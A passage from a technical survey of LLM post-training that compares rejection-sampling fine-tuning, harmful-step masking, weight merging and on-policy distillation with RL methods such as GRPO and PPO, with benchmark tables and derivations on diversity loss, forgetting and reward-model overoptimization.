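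These gains are small. Toolathlon-Verified has 108 tasks, so 1.85 points means two more tasks solved. Both methods supplied the same number of trajectories, so the gain can't come from more examples. It may come from the mix of tasks, since retrying single units gets more hard workflows into the training set. The method should also use less compute per accepted trajectory, because it rarely repeats work that was already correct.

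Other changes to the data had a larger effect. Mao and colleagues used the teacher's failures to find and fix faulty tools, impossible tasks and incorrect verifiers. Three rounds of repairs, with the same tasks and sampling budget, raised the Toolathlon-Verified score by 5.25 points. Running the tasks in two more agent harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory) raised the score from 32.41% to 45.99%, although this may also have added training examples. For this pipeline, the quality and variety of the attempts seem to have mattered more than whether the filter was applied to units or whole trajectories.

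Mao and colleagues then applied the same idea to RL. The student samples several attempts at one unit from the same starting state and learns from that unit's result. For the 14B student, this raised the Claw-Eval score from 35.23% after SFT to 43.77%, compared with 41.64% for GRPO with a reward for the whole trajectory. On τ²-Bench, which tests conversations with simulated customers, rewarding each unit separately raised the score from 64.04% to 67.63%, while GRPO on whole trajectories lowered it to 63.20%. Local verification therefore helped RL after SFT as well as the selection of SFT data.

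### Learning from failed attempts without copying the mistakes

Many tasks don't divide into parts that each have their own verifier. In software engineering, an agent may read files, edit code and run tests for dozens of steps before anyone can tell whether it has fixed the bug. In *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning*, Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find the bad steps in failed attempts, so that a student model could still learn from the other steps.

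They started with a public collection of about 25,000 agent trajectories, of which 61% had failed to fix the problem. They sampled 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed ones. Claude 4 Sonnet then labelled each step of the failed trajectories as good, unnecessary or harmful, at a total cost of $660. The student, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model, trained on the usual SFT loss with a weight on each step:

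$$-\sum_t w_t \sum_j \log p(a_{t,j} \mid \text{everything before it}),$$

where $a_{t,j}$ is token $j$ of the agent's action at step $t$. The weight $w_t$ is 0 for a harmful step and 1 for any other. Every step of a successful trajectory has a weight of 1.

A harmful step stays in the context, but the student is not trained to produce it. If the agent edits the wrong file and then notices, the student can learn to notice the mistake without learning to make it. WEFT, by contrast, deletes failed attempts at a unit, so the student sees only mistakes that the teacher recovered from within a successful unit.

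Slinko and colleagues tested the results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems:

| Training data | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.0% |
| 5,000 failed trajectories | 28.5% |
| 5,000 failed, harmful steps masked | 29.7% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed | 28.5% |
| 5,000 successful | 30.9% |
| 5,000 successful and 5,000 failed, harmful steps in the failed ones masked | 32.2% |

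The second row helps isolate the effect of selection. Training only on failed trajectories raised the score from 7.0% to 28.5%, and training on the same number of successful ones raised it just 2.4 points more. Most of the gain in this experiment therefore came from imitating a more capable agent, whether or not it succeeded. Selection could account for a very different share of the gain when a model trains on its own samples.

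Masking raised the score on the combined data by 3.7 points, to 1.3 points above training on successful trajectories alone. That 1.3-point difference is about as large as the variation between training runs, since two models trained with different random seeds differed by 1.1 points on average. To check the result, Slinko and colleagues repeated the training on failed trajectories, three times without masking and twice with it. Masking added 1.1 points in these runs, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 1.8, so it probably helps a little, although five runs are few.

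Claude's labels were inaccurate. On 444 steps that people had also labelled, it found only 28% of the harmful steps, and 40% of the steps it labelled harmful were not. When Slinko and colleagues masked steps in the successful trajectories too, the score fell from 32.2% to 29.4%. One explanation is that a successful result is better evidence about a trajectory than this critic's labels, so the critic is useful mainly where the result gives no reason to trust the steps. A more accurate critic might also help on successful trajectories.

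Training on successful trajectories alone and training on the masked combination both gave a pass@7 of 45.8%. Masking made the student a little more reliable but did not extend the range of problems it could solve.

### Fine-tuning after RL on other developers' samples

MBZUAI put SFT after RL in the pipeline for its largest K2-Horizon model, which has 375 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. It first combined five RL specialists into one model. It then looked for remaining weaknesses, such as difficulty with unfamiliar harness formats, and trained the model on demonstrations aimed at them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 generated most of the tasks and trajectories.

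The SFT stage used 330 billion tokens, about 77 times as many as were in DeepSeek-R1's fine-tuning set of 800,000 samples. For the first 280 billion tokens, MBZUAI kept the learning rate constant and used all the trajectories, correct or not. For the last 50 billion, about 15% of the total, it lowered the learning rate and repeated only the correct trajectories.

This is mainly distillation rather than self-training, with some filtering at the end. The two teachers could supply skills that K2-Horizon had never shown, so an improvement at this stage is weak evidence about how much selection helps or what SFT adds to a model's own RL.

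Slinko and colleagues' student model learned a lot from failed trajectories alone, which gives some support for training on unfiltered ones. But the same model did worse when trained on a mixture of successes and failures than on successes alone. Leaving the correct trajectories until last may limit that damage, though MBZUAI's account of the stage reports no score for a run that used only correct ones.

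Post-training the largest model took 13.3 days, of which SFT took 8.6 and RL 4.7. Training on long tasks had made the 3.7B and 7B models prone to endless repetition, so MBZUAI then added a short stage of preference training on pairs built from the models' own repetitive outputs.

### Merging the weights instead of the samples

Before that SFT stage, MBZUAI merged the five specialists' weights without generating any text. All five had started from the same checkpoint, so each is that checkpoint plus a set of weight changes. Averaging these changes, the simplest way to merge them, would shrink any change made by only one specialist to a fifth of its size.

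For many weights, MBZUAI therefore averaged only over the specialists that had changed them. If the search specialist alone raises a weight by 0.01, the merged model keeps the full increase. If two specialists raise it by 0.01 and 0.03, the increase in the merged model is 0.02.

Every specialist changes the attention layers, which process every token, so these layers needed a different method. Singular value decomposition splits a matrix into directions and the strength of each direction. MBZUAI kept the strengths from the original checkpoint and combined the specialists' changes to the directions. Rebuilding each specialist with the original strengths lost a median of only 1.4% of its change, so very little of RL's effect on these layers was in the strengths.

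The merge took a few minutes and gave these results:

| Benchmark | Before RL | Specialist | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (web search) | 59.2 | 62.5 | 68.1 |
| τ³-Banking (customer service) | 11.0 | 24.0 | 19.5 |
| GDPval (office work) | 45.2 | 58.7 | 59.3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 15.9 | 20.5 | 20.0 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 53.0 | 60.7 | 65.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 37.8 | no specialist | 46.1 |

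The merged model kept most of the specialists' gains and outperformed the relevant specialist on BrowseComp, GDPval and IFBench. It also improved on Terminal-Bench, which had no specialist. It lost the most on the banking test, about a third of the specialist's gain.

Most of these results look better than MintAct's, particularly on the desktop, but the models differ too much in size and task for a fair comparison of merging methods. Weight merging also requires the specialists to share an architecture and a starting checkpoint, and the methods MBZUAI used assume the specialists have stayed close to that checkpoint. Filtered samples can come from any model, including a larger one or one from another company.

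### On-policy distillation

For DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek used rejection sampling to select answers from specialist models, then fine-tuned the final model on the selected answers. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it still uses SFT and then GRPO to train a specialist for each domain, including mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction following. But it now combines the specialists by on-policy distillation, in which the student model generates the answers and the specialists, as teachers, grade them.

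One step of training goes roughly as follows:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the student's answer. At each position, it computes the probability that it would have given to every possible next token.
3. The loss compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's, position by position.
4. The developer updates the student, which then writes new answers.

DeepSeek uses the reverse KL divergence for the comparison. At position $t$ of an answer $y$ to prompt $x$, it is

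$$\sum_v \pi_S(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \log \frac{\pi_S(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary, $\pi_S$ is the student and $\pi_T$ is the teacher. The term is large when the student gives a high probability to a token that the teacher considers unlikely.

Suppose there are three possible tokens. The student gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the teacher gives them 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The divergence is $0.6 \log 3 + 0.3 \log \tfrac{3}{7}$, or about 0.41 nats, and reducing it moves probability from the first token to the second.

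A version that needs less computation uses only the token the student wrote. In the example, this gives 1.10, −0.85 or 0, depending on the token. These values average 0.41 over many samples, but a single value is a very noisy estimate. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4 uses the whole vocabulary. It also suggests that losing the teacher's probabilities for the other tokens may do more damage when a student learns from many specialists than when it learns short outputs from one teacher.

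Using the whole vocabulary takes a lot of memory. K2-Horizon's largest model, for example, has a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. At two bytes per number, a teacher with that vocabulary would produce about 5 GB of scores for a single 10,000-token answer. The model's last internal layer has only 6,144 numbers per token, or about 0.12 GB for the same answer, and the scores can be recomputed from it when needed. The survey describes DeepSeek-V4 as storing this layer to save memory. DeepSeek also loads each teacher's weights only when needed and sorts the samples by teacher.

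### What changes when the student writes the answers

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning on a specialist's answers teaches the student what to do in situations the specialist reached. When the student later makes a mistake the specialist wouldn't have made, it may be in a situation unlike any in its training data. On-policy distillation trains the student in the situations its own choices lead to, as RL does, but with much more feedback. A verifier might give one score for a trajectory of 10,000 tokens, while distillation compares the student with the teacher at every token.

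On-policy distillation also uses the reverse KL divergence to make bad tokens less likely. Fine-tuning on selected answers does not do this directly, and masking harmful steps only stops the student from learning them. BOND's loss included the same kind of divergence, with the best-of-n distribution as the target instead of a teacher.

On-policy distillation uses the teacher as the standard of correctness, so the loss reaches zero when the student copies the teacher exactly, including its errors, whereas rejection sampling removes the errors that its verifier can detect. The teacher may also be a poor guide when the student's partial answer is one the teacher would never have written.

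DeepSeek's change of method suggests that it prefers on-policy distillation for merging specialists, but doesn't show how much better distillation works. MBZUAI used both approaches in one family of models. Its 0.9-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model had no SFT stage and went through on-policy distillation from several teachers after weight merging, while the larger models all had an SFT stage. These pipelines differ in many other ways, so they can't be used to compare the two approaches either.

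The choice of method also depends on access to the teacher. On-policy distillation needs the teacher's probabilities for text that the student wrote, and it is simplest when both models use the same tokenizer, although the survey mentions software that can handle different ones. A developer can get these probabilities from its own specialists, but a commercial service usually returns only text. Gao and colleagues used proprietary models to generate MintAct's first tool-use trajectories. With teachers like those, the practical option is still to collect answers, check them and fine-tune on the ones that pass.

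## What repeated rounds do to a model

When a developer repeats rejection-sampling fine-tuning, each round's model generates the training data for the next, so a small bias can grow. Answers can become less varied, and skills that the training prompts don't cover can fade. Errors in the scorer can start to determine which answers the developer keeps, and faulty reasoning that happens to reach the right answer can stay in the data.

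### Fewer kinds of answer

Selecting correct answers doesn't have to reduce the variety among them. Suppose a model solves a problem by method A nine times as often as by method B, and both methods always work. The correct answers then have the same 9:1 ratio, and a model that imitated them exactly would use the two methods in that ratio too.

Low sampling temperatures can change this ratio. Temperature $T$ raises the ratio between two tokens' probabilities to the power $1/T$, so if a single token decides between A and B, sampling at 0.7 turns 9:1 into 23:1. If the model learns that ratio and is sampled at 0.7 again, the ratio becomes 89:1, and a third round makes it 605:1. Chance can also change the ratio, because at 9:1 a developer who keeps only four correct answers has a 66% chance of keeping none that use method B.

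Zeng, Huang and colleagues (*B-STaR*, 2024) tracked how the variety of answers changed as they trained Mistral-7B on mathematics. They ran nine rounds of 500 steps each and sampled 32 answers per problem. They measured exploration by how often the samples included several distinct correct answers, and the scorer's ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones by how often its top-ranked answers were all correct.

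When solutions were filtered only by the final answer, the variety of equations in the correct ones fell sharply. According to the paper's abstract, the scorer also became less effective, but its ability to discriminate kept improving on the MATH benchmark. The evidence for a loss of variety is therefore stronger than the evidence for a less effective scorer.

The main experiment sampled 64 answers per problem and compared several ways of running the rounds. The last column gives the share of problems with at least four distinct correct answers among 32 samples.

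| Training | GSM8K, one answer | MATH, one answer | MATH, pass@32 | MATH, four distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 36.6 | 17.0 | 60.8 | 31.2 |
| ReST-EM (restart each round) | 40.5 | 22.8 | 60.0 | 33.6 |
| Continue from the last model | 42.8 | 24.2 | 63.4 | 38.2 |
| Continue, keeping the optimizer state | 44.0 | 23.0 | 57.2 | 38.2 |
| Continue, keeping the optimizer state, with a reward model | 46.8 | 23.2 | 62.6 | 39.2 |
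| B-STaR | 53.8 | 27.8 | 67.2 | 42.2 |

Keeping the optimizer state without a reward model raised single-answer accuracy on MATH by 6.0 points over SFT but lowered pass@32, the share of problems solved at least once in 32 attempts, by 3.6 points, or 18 of the 500 test problems. Pass@32 doesn't always fall, since continuing without the optimizer state raised it.

The reward model scores each step of a solution. Zeng and colleagues took the lowest step score, between −1 and 1, added 1 if the final answer was correct, and initially kept solutions that totalled more than 0. They suggest this preserves variety by favouring good reasoning. But almost any solution with a correct answer passes, and so does one with a wrong answer if all its steps score above 0. The filter is therefore looser than a plain answer check, which may partly explain why it kept more variety.

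B-STaR adjusts the temperature and the reward threshold before each round. It tries different combinations on 600 training problems and picks the one with the highest average balance score. For a problem with $n$ selected answers, of which $n'$ are correct and distinct, the score is

$$\min\left(\frac{n'}{n^*}, 1\right)\cdot\frac{n'}{n},$$

where $n^*$ is the number of correct answers wanted per problem, 6 in this experiment. Selecting six distinct correct answers scores 1. Selecting only three, all correct, scores 0.5, and so does selecting twelve of which six are correct.

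B-STaR raised the temperature from 0.5 in the first round to 1.1 by the fifth and lowered the threshold from 0 to −0.1. Touvron and colleagues also found that Llama 2 needed a higher temperature after RLHF. Using B-STaR's final settings from the start gave 18.2% on MATH, compared with 23.2% for the default settings, so the gradual change seems to matter. With the stronger Llama 3.1 8B, B-STaR scored 29.2% on MATH, only one point above ReST-EM with the reward model.

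### Whether fine-tuning keeps more variety than RL

In theory, fine-tuning on correct samples should preserve more variety than RL. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the direction of the KL divergence. As the KL penalty in RL gets weaker, both methods have nearly the same target, the original policy restricted to correct answers. SFT minimizes the divergence of the target from the model, while RL minimizes the reverse, the same two directions that appear in BOND's loss.

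Suppose the target uses two methods equally often and the model stops using one. The divergence that SFT minimizes becomes infinite, because the model assigns zero probability to half of the correct answers. The divergence that RL minimizes is only $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, because everything the model still writes is correct.

Kruszewski and colleagues tested losses between these two extremes on a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check them. A loss nearer the SFT end solved the most problems when the model had 256 attempts at each, while losses very close to the RL end did best with a single attempt. This supports the theory, but the main comparison doesn't include rejection-sampling fine-tuning. It also doesn't cover repeated rounds, where each model is trained on the filtered output of the previous one, which may already produce a narrower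 range of outputs than the original model.

Reports from 2026 are less encouraging. *MusaCoder* (2026) describes a model that writes low-level GPU programs. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning on programs that passed verification "severely constricted the output distribution", which left less variety for the RL stage that followed. To counter this, the developers grouped similar programs and kept four to eight varied solutions per prompt.

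Chen, Liu and Meng (2026) say in *SED-SFT* that even ordinary SFT can make a model's answers less varied. They changed the loss to encourage variety at tokens where the model has room to explore. After RL, the average score on eight mathematics benchmarks was higher with the new loss than with the standard one, by 2.06 points for a 3B Llama model and 1.20 points for a 7B Qwen model.

These results don't necessarily contradict the theory. SFT trains a model to cover the answers in its training data, so if the data has only a few answers per prompt, the loss does nothing to preserve the others.

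Changing the sampling method can also make solutions more varied. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) tests injecting random embeddings (vectors like those that represent tokens inside the model) while sampling from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. With the same number of attempts, this method found at least one correct solution for 49.68% of a set of hard problems, compared with 23.75% for ordinary sampling. One round of fine-tuning on the correct solutions raised the average score on five benchmarks from 40.26% to 43.77%, compared with 42.11% for ordinary sampling. Covering about twice as many hard problems therefore improved the final score by only 1.66 points.

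*EmbodiedMind* (2026), on models for physical agents, instead changes the mix of prompts. It keeps prompts the model solves only some of the time, plus a limited share of easy ones, to prevent an early collapse in variety. It drops prompts the model never answers correctly, including some of the hard prompts that Meta tried to preserve for Llama 3.

### Skills that the training prompts don't cover

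Fine-tuning on selected answers does not protect skills that the prompts and the scorer leave out. If each round continues from the previous model's weights, losses in those skills can accumulate. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied such losses in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, mainly with OpenLLaMA-3B, which they had already fine-tuned on conversations.

"Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF" ran ten rounds of RAFT on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues, sampling 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts per round. As the reward rose, the model kept getting worse at reading comprehension and French-to-English translation. It got better at commonsense questions at first, then worse. The paper shows the size of these losses only in charts. A developer who tracked only the reward would have missed them, so unrelated skills are worth testing after every round.

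The most effective remedy they found was to average the weights from before and after this training:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{before}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{after}}.$$

Averaging recovered some of the lost ability but usually lowered reward. It gave a better trade-off than nearly all the alternatives, which included stopping early, penalizing changes to the weights and training only small added matrices. Lin and colleagues recommend a ratio of 0.2, which they say reduces forgetting without hurting alignment. In their formula, that would keep only a fifth of the change made by training. This would very likely lower reward, so a developer should check which model the 0.2 applies to before using it.

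Averaging only the lowest third of the layers improved both the reward and the scores on other tasks. Lin and colleagues then developed a version with a separate averaging ratio for each group of layers. On Zephyr-7B-β, a model trained with DPO, this version raised the reading comprehension score from 37.47 to 38.93 and the translation score from 36.55 to 37.23. These figures do not show how much of its earlier ability the model recovered.

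Another option is to mix some pretraining data into the fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues tried up to four times as much pretraining data as alignment data, or about 1.6 billion tokens. Mixing beat averaging on reading comprehension but did worse on commonsense questions and translation. Those tokens were only about 0.1% of the pretraining corpus, so they may have contained too few examples of some skills.

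If each round restarts from the pretrained model, damage to the weights doesn't build up, but the model can still lose skills because of the training data, as may have happened with Llama 2's rhyming poems. A lower score doesn't always mean the model has lost knowledge, as DeepSeek-R1's recovery on C-Eval suggests.

### When the scorer's errors take over

Selecting by reward also favours answers that the reward model overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as this selection gets stronger. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the standard of true quality. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against the smaller models with best-of-n or PPO.

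With both methods, true quality rose at first and then fell, even though the smaller model's score kept rising. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the true quality $R$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{PPO}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficients differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, $\alpha$ is the initial rate of improvement, $\beta$ determines how quickly overoptimization sets in, and quality peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Larger reward models had a lower $\beta$, so they allowed more selection before quality declined. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, then checked its predictions up to $n = 60{,}000$.

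If the reward model's errors were independent, normally distributed noise, true quality would rise more slowly than the score but never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the actual fall in quality mainly to answers becoming less like those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers after the extra text stops being useful.

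PPO needed much more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to achieve the same improvement and to reach the point of overoptimization, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. Their true quality was more similar at equal scores from the smaller reward model than at equal KL divergence. PPO started with a larger gap between score and true quality, but its true quality peaked higher. Adding a KL penalty to PPO did not measurably improve true quality at a given divergence and had much the same effect as stopping early.

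A fixed $n$ limits how far one round of best-of-n can go. The bound is 2.43 nats for 30 answers, and it takes about 60,000 answers to reach 10 nats. Repeating the rounds weakens this limit. As with BOND's repeated best-of-2, $k$ ideal rounds with the same scorer would be equivalent to one round of best-of-$n^k$. The table applies Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula to rounds of best-of-30, with made-up coefficients of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$:

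| Rounds | Equivalent $n$ | Bound on KL, in nats | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 900 | 5.80 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 27,000 | 9.20 | 0.73 |
| 4 | 810,000 | 12.60 | 0.40 |

Four rounds use 120 answers per prompt but select as strongly as picking the best of 810,000. Real models would probably change more slowly, as the RAFT models did. Restarting from the pretrained model doesn't stop the selection from compounding, because the answers still come from the latest policy.

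A sign of overoptimization is a reward that keeps rising while scores from people or an independent judge level off or fall. RAFT continues until the reward stops rising, so it would not catch this. The usual remedy is to collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model between rounds, as Meta did for Llama 2. For RL, Gao and colleagues calculated that dividing the same distance $d$ into $k$ stages, each with a new reward model, would add $\beta d \log k$ to the final quality. They assumed that the coefficients stay the same across stages and that the distances add up, and they did not test the prediction.

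Overoptimization also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the PPO formula also fits DPO-style training, with quality measured by GPT-4-judged win rates. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) still treats Gao and colleagues' experiment as the closest precedent, but notes that it gave no explicit law for the effect of more preference data. Developers therefore can't use the experiment to calculate how many new comparisons each round needs.

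### Correct answers with faulty reasoning

Checking only the final answer can't distinguish a sound solution from a lucky guess or one with errors that cancel out. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but they counted every solution with the right final answer as correct and did not measure how many had faulty steps.

Further rounds don't remove solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. Suppose a model solves a problem with sound reasoning 30% of the time, reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning 10% of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. Of the solutions that pass the filter, 25% have faulty reasoning. A model that imitated them exactly would always get this problem right, but a quarter of its solutions would still be faulty, and all of those would pass the next round's check. The faulty method may fail on new problems, so a growing gap between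 accuracy on training problems and on new ones is a warning sign, although ordinary overfitting can also cause it.

Checking the steps as well can help. In the same example, a checker that rejected 80% of the faulty solutions and 10% of the sound ones would cut the faulty share from 25% to about 7%. Repeating the check would help less if it kept missing the same kinds of error. Current checkers may be much less accurate, as Claude was when it labelled agents' steps for Slinko and colleagues.

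The developer would also need to require both a correct answer and a minimum score for every step, because combining the checks into one score, as B-STaR does, would let most of the faulty solutions through.

Accepted formal proofs largely avoid faulty reasoning, because Lean rejects any proof with an invalid step. For most other tasks, a developer who wants to know how often accepted answers contain faulty reasoning has to have people check the steps in a sample after each round.

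## Controlled comparisons with full reinforcement learning

Developers rarely compare rejection-sampling fine-tuning with full RL from the same starting point. Researchers have done so on smaller models, where training on correct samples alone scored anywhere from 18 points above full RL to 18 points below it. Mathematically, the two methods start with the same update but differ in later ones, which helps explain both outcomes.

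### The first update

Let $C(x)$ be the set of correct answers to prompt $x$. The model's success rate on the prompt is

$$p_\theta(x) = \sum_{y \in C(x)} \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

The derivative of $\log \pi$ is $\nabla\pi/\pi$, so $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$, and therefore

$$\nabla p_\theta(x) = \sum_{y \in C(x)} \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\mathbb{1}(y \in C(x))\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

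Zelikman and colleagues gave this expression for STaR. It is an average SFT gradient in which wrong answers count as zero. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, follows the same gradient when the reward is 1 or 0 and there is no baseline. So if a developer samples from the current model, keeps every correct answer and takes one gradient step, that step has the same expected direction as a REINFORCE step.

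A baseline is a number, usually an average reward, that REINFORCE can subtract from each reward. Subtracting it gives wrong answers a negative weight but doesn't change the expected gradient. The probabilities of all answers add up to 1, so the average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ over all answers is zero. It follows that

$$\nabla p_\theta(x) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\mathbb{1}(y \notin C(x))\,\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big].$$

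On the first step, making wrong answers less likely has the same expected effect as making correct ones more likely. Wrong answers are still useful because they provide a second estimate of the gradient, and combining the two can reduce the noise.

### Where the methods separate

After the first step, the samples come from an older version of the model, and rejection-sampling fine-tuning often keeps training on them for several epochs. PPO and GRPO take only a few steps on each batch and use the probability ratio $\rho$ and clipping to limit the effect of stale samples.

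Ignoring failures also matters more after the first step. Training on a sampled correct answer makes every other answer less likely, including correct ones that weren't sampled, whereas lowering the probability of a wrong answer frees probability for all the others. A model that trains only on its successes may therefore lose variety faster than one that also trains on its failures.

The methods also weight prompts differently. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that several algorithms maximize the average over prompts of an increasing function of $p$, the model's probability of answering correctly. REINFORCE maximizes the average of $p$ itself. If the developer averages the gradient over the correct answers to each prompt, so that every solved prompt counts equally, the function is close to $\log p$. For GRPO it is close to $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$.

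The table shows the weights on $\nabla p$ that their formulas give for the three prompts from the earlier example, with 16 answers to each. The GRPO column leaves out the small constant that GRPO adds to the standard deviation.

| Success rate $p$ | Every correct answer counts equally (REINFORCE) | Every solved prompt counts equally | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 4.9 | 2.3 |
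| 0.02 | 1 | 13.8 | 3.6 |

The rule for selecting answers determines which objective the fine-tuning follows. Davis and Recht use the term "rejection sampling" for the version in the third column. Pooling every correct answer gives the version in the second column, and capping the number of answers per prompt gives something in between.

*ANCORA* (2026), which describes a self-play training method, deliberately uses the $\log p$ weighting, so a single success in eight attempts counts eight times as much as in REINFORCE. *ANCORA* also notes that $\nabla \log p$ equals the sum of $\tfrac{1}{k}\nabla\,\text{pass@}k$ over all $k$, so this objective rewards solving a problem at least once in many attempts.

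Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer one weighting over another. With a single question, or a model flexible enough to solve every question, all the weightings have the same best solution. The weighting can still affect which problems a model learns first, and real training runs stop long before they reach the best solution.

### Expert iteration and PPO on Llama 2

Havrilla, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Reason with Reinforcement Learning*, compared PPO with expert iteration, their name for repeated rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They trained the 7B and 13B Llama 2 models on GSM8K. In each round of expert iteration, the model wrote 96 answers to every training question. The researchers removed wrong answers and duplicates, added the rest to the data from earlier rounds, and fine-tuned the pretrained model again on the combined data. PPO started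 from a checkpoint fine-tuned on human solutions, and the same checkpoint generated the first round of answers for expert iteration.

| Training | 7B, one answer | 7B, pass@96 | 13B, one answer | 13B, pass@96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on human solutions | 41% | 72% | 48% | 84% |
| Expert iteration, two rounds | 48% | 80% | 53% | 88% |
| PPO, reward for correctness | 44% | 77% | 51% | 85% |
| PPO, guided by a reward model | 46% | 79% | 51% | 83% |

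Expert iteration scored higher in every column, though often by only a point or two. When neither method could use the human solutions, they nearly tied on GSM8K, with 31% for expert iteration and 32% for PPO at 7B, and 40% and 41% at 13B. On SVAMP, another set of word problems, expert iteration scored 58% to PPO's 44% at 7B, and 69% to 51% at 13B.

Expert iteration used far more samples than PPO. It drew 96 answers per question, or about 717,000 per round on GSM8K's 7,473 questions, while PPO reached its best accuracy after about 60,000. Both took about a day because PPO's memory needs slowed its sampling. In the runs without human solutions, Havrilla and colleagues also tried expert iteration with four answers per question. It then needed about as many samples as PPO, and its final accuracy was a few points lower than with 96.

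The PPO runs trained only small added matrices (LoRA) and needed a KL penalty to avoid collapse, so PPO might have done better with a better setup. Havrilla and colleagues suggest instead that neither method explored much beyond what the model could already find. They expected PPO to have an advantage when the reward model is unreliable, since nothing stops expert iteration from drifting away from the original policy. They cite, among other work, the translation study by Gulcehre and colleagues, but in that study ReST finished well ahead of PPO on reward.

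### RAFT++ and GRPO

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) removed most of the difference in how often the two methods sample. In every iteration, the current model wrote four answers to each of 1,024 prompts, drawn from about 860,000 mathematics problems. RAFT trained on the correct answers, and RAFT++ added the probability ratio and clipping from PPO. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, with 16 answers per problem.

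| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-base | Llama 3.2 3B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| Reinforce-Rej | 56.4 | 28.5 |

GRPO beat plain RAFT by 4.0 and 2.5 points, but RAFT++ by only 0.2 and 0.8. RAFT++ handles stale samples better by adding an importance-sampling ratio and clipping, which closed most of the gap without any learning from wrong answers. Adding the ratio without clipping made RAFT worse. Xiong and colleagues report one score per method and no variation across runs, so the smallest differences may be noise.

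RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, then slowed after about 100 iterations and fell behind. Over the same period, its entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, dropped much faster than GRPO's. When entropy is low, the model's attempts at a problem resemble one another, and fewer of them lead to new solutions.

To test this explanation, Xiong and colleagues raised the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28, which lets the probability of unlikely tokens increase more. Entropy stayed higher and the Llama model did better late in training. This supports the link between entropy and the slowdown, and shows that part of the problem can be fixed without negative samples.

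The result conflicts with the theory that SFT should preserve more variety than RL. This may be because each RAFT++ iteration uses at most four answers per prompt, all from a model whose outputs earlier iterations have already made less varied.

### Prompts with only wrong answers

Xiong and colleagues also analysed REINFORCE to find out why GRPO did better. Their version of REINFORCE uses a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, with no baseline. If all four answers to a prompt are wrong, it lowers the probability of all four, with no correct answer to reinforce. GRPO's advantages in that case are all zero, so it skips the prompt.

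Removing prompts whose sampled answers were all wrong improved REINFORCE the most, while removing those whose answers were all correct helped little. Normalizing rewards by their standard deviation, as GRPO does, added almost nothing. Reinforce-Rej removes both kinds of prompt and matches GRPO.

Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's main advantage comes from this filtering. That is an advantage over REINFORCE but not over ordinary rejection sampling with a verifier, which already drops prompts that have no correct answer. Removing those prompts can't be all that matters, because subtracting the mean reward also gives them zero weight, yet it didn't raise the training reward. The size of the remaining updates may matter too.

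### Whether GRPO is just filtered fine-tuning

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues argue in *RL in Name Only?* (2025) that GRPO is barely RL. In games and robotics, an RL algorithm has to determine which of many actions led to a reward. GRPO gives a finished answer one score and applies it equally to every token, so writing the answer is in effect a single action. Without the KL penalty and clipping, GRPO's gradient is a weighted sum of SFT gradients, with positive weights for correct answers and negative weights for wrong ones.

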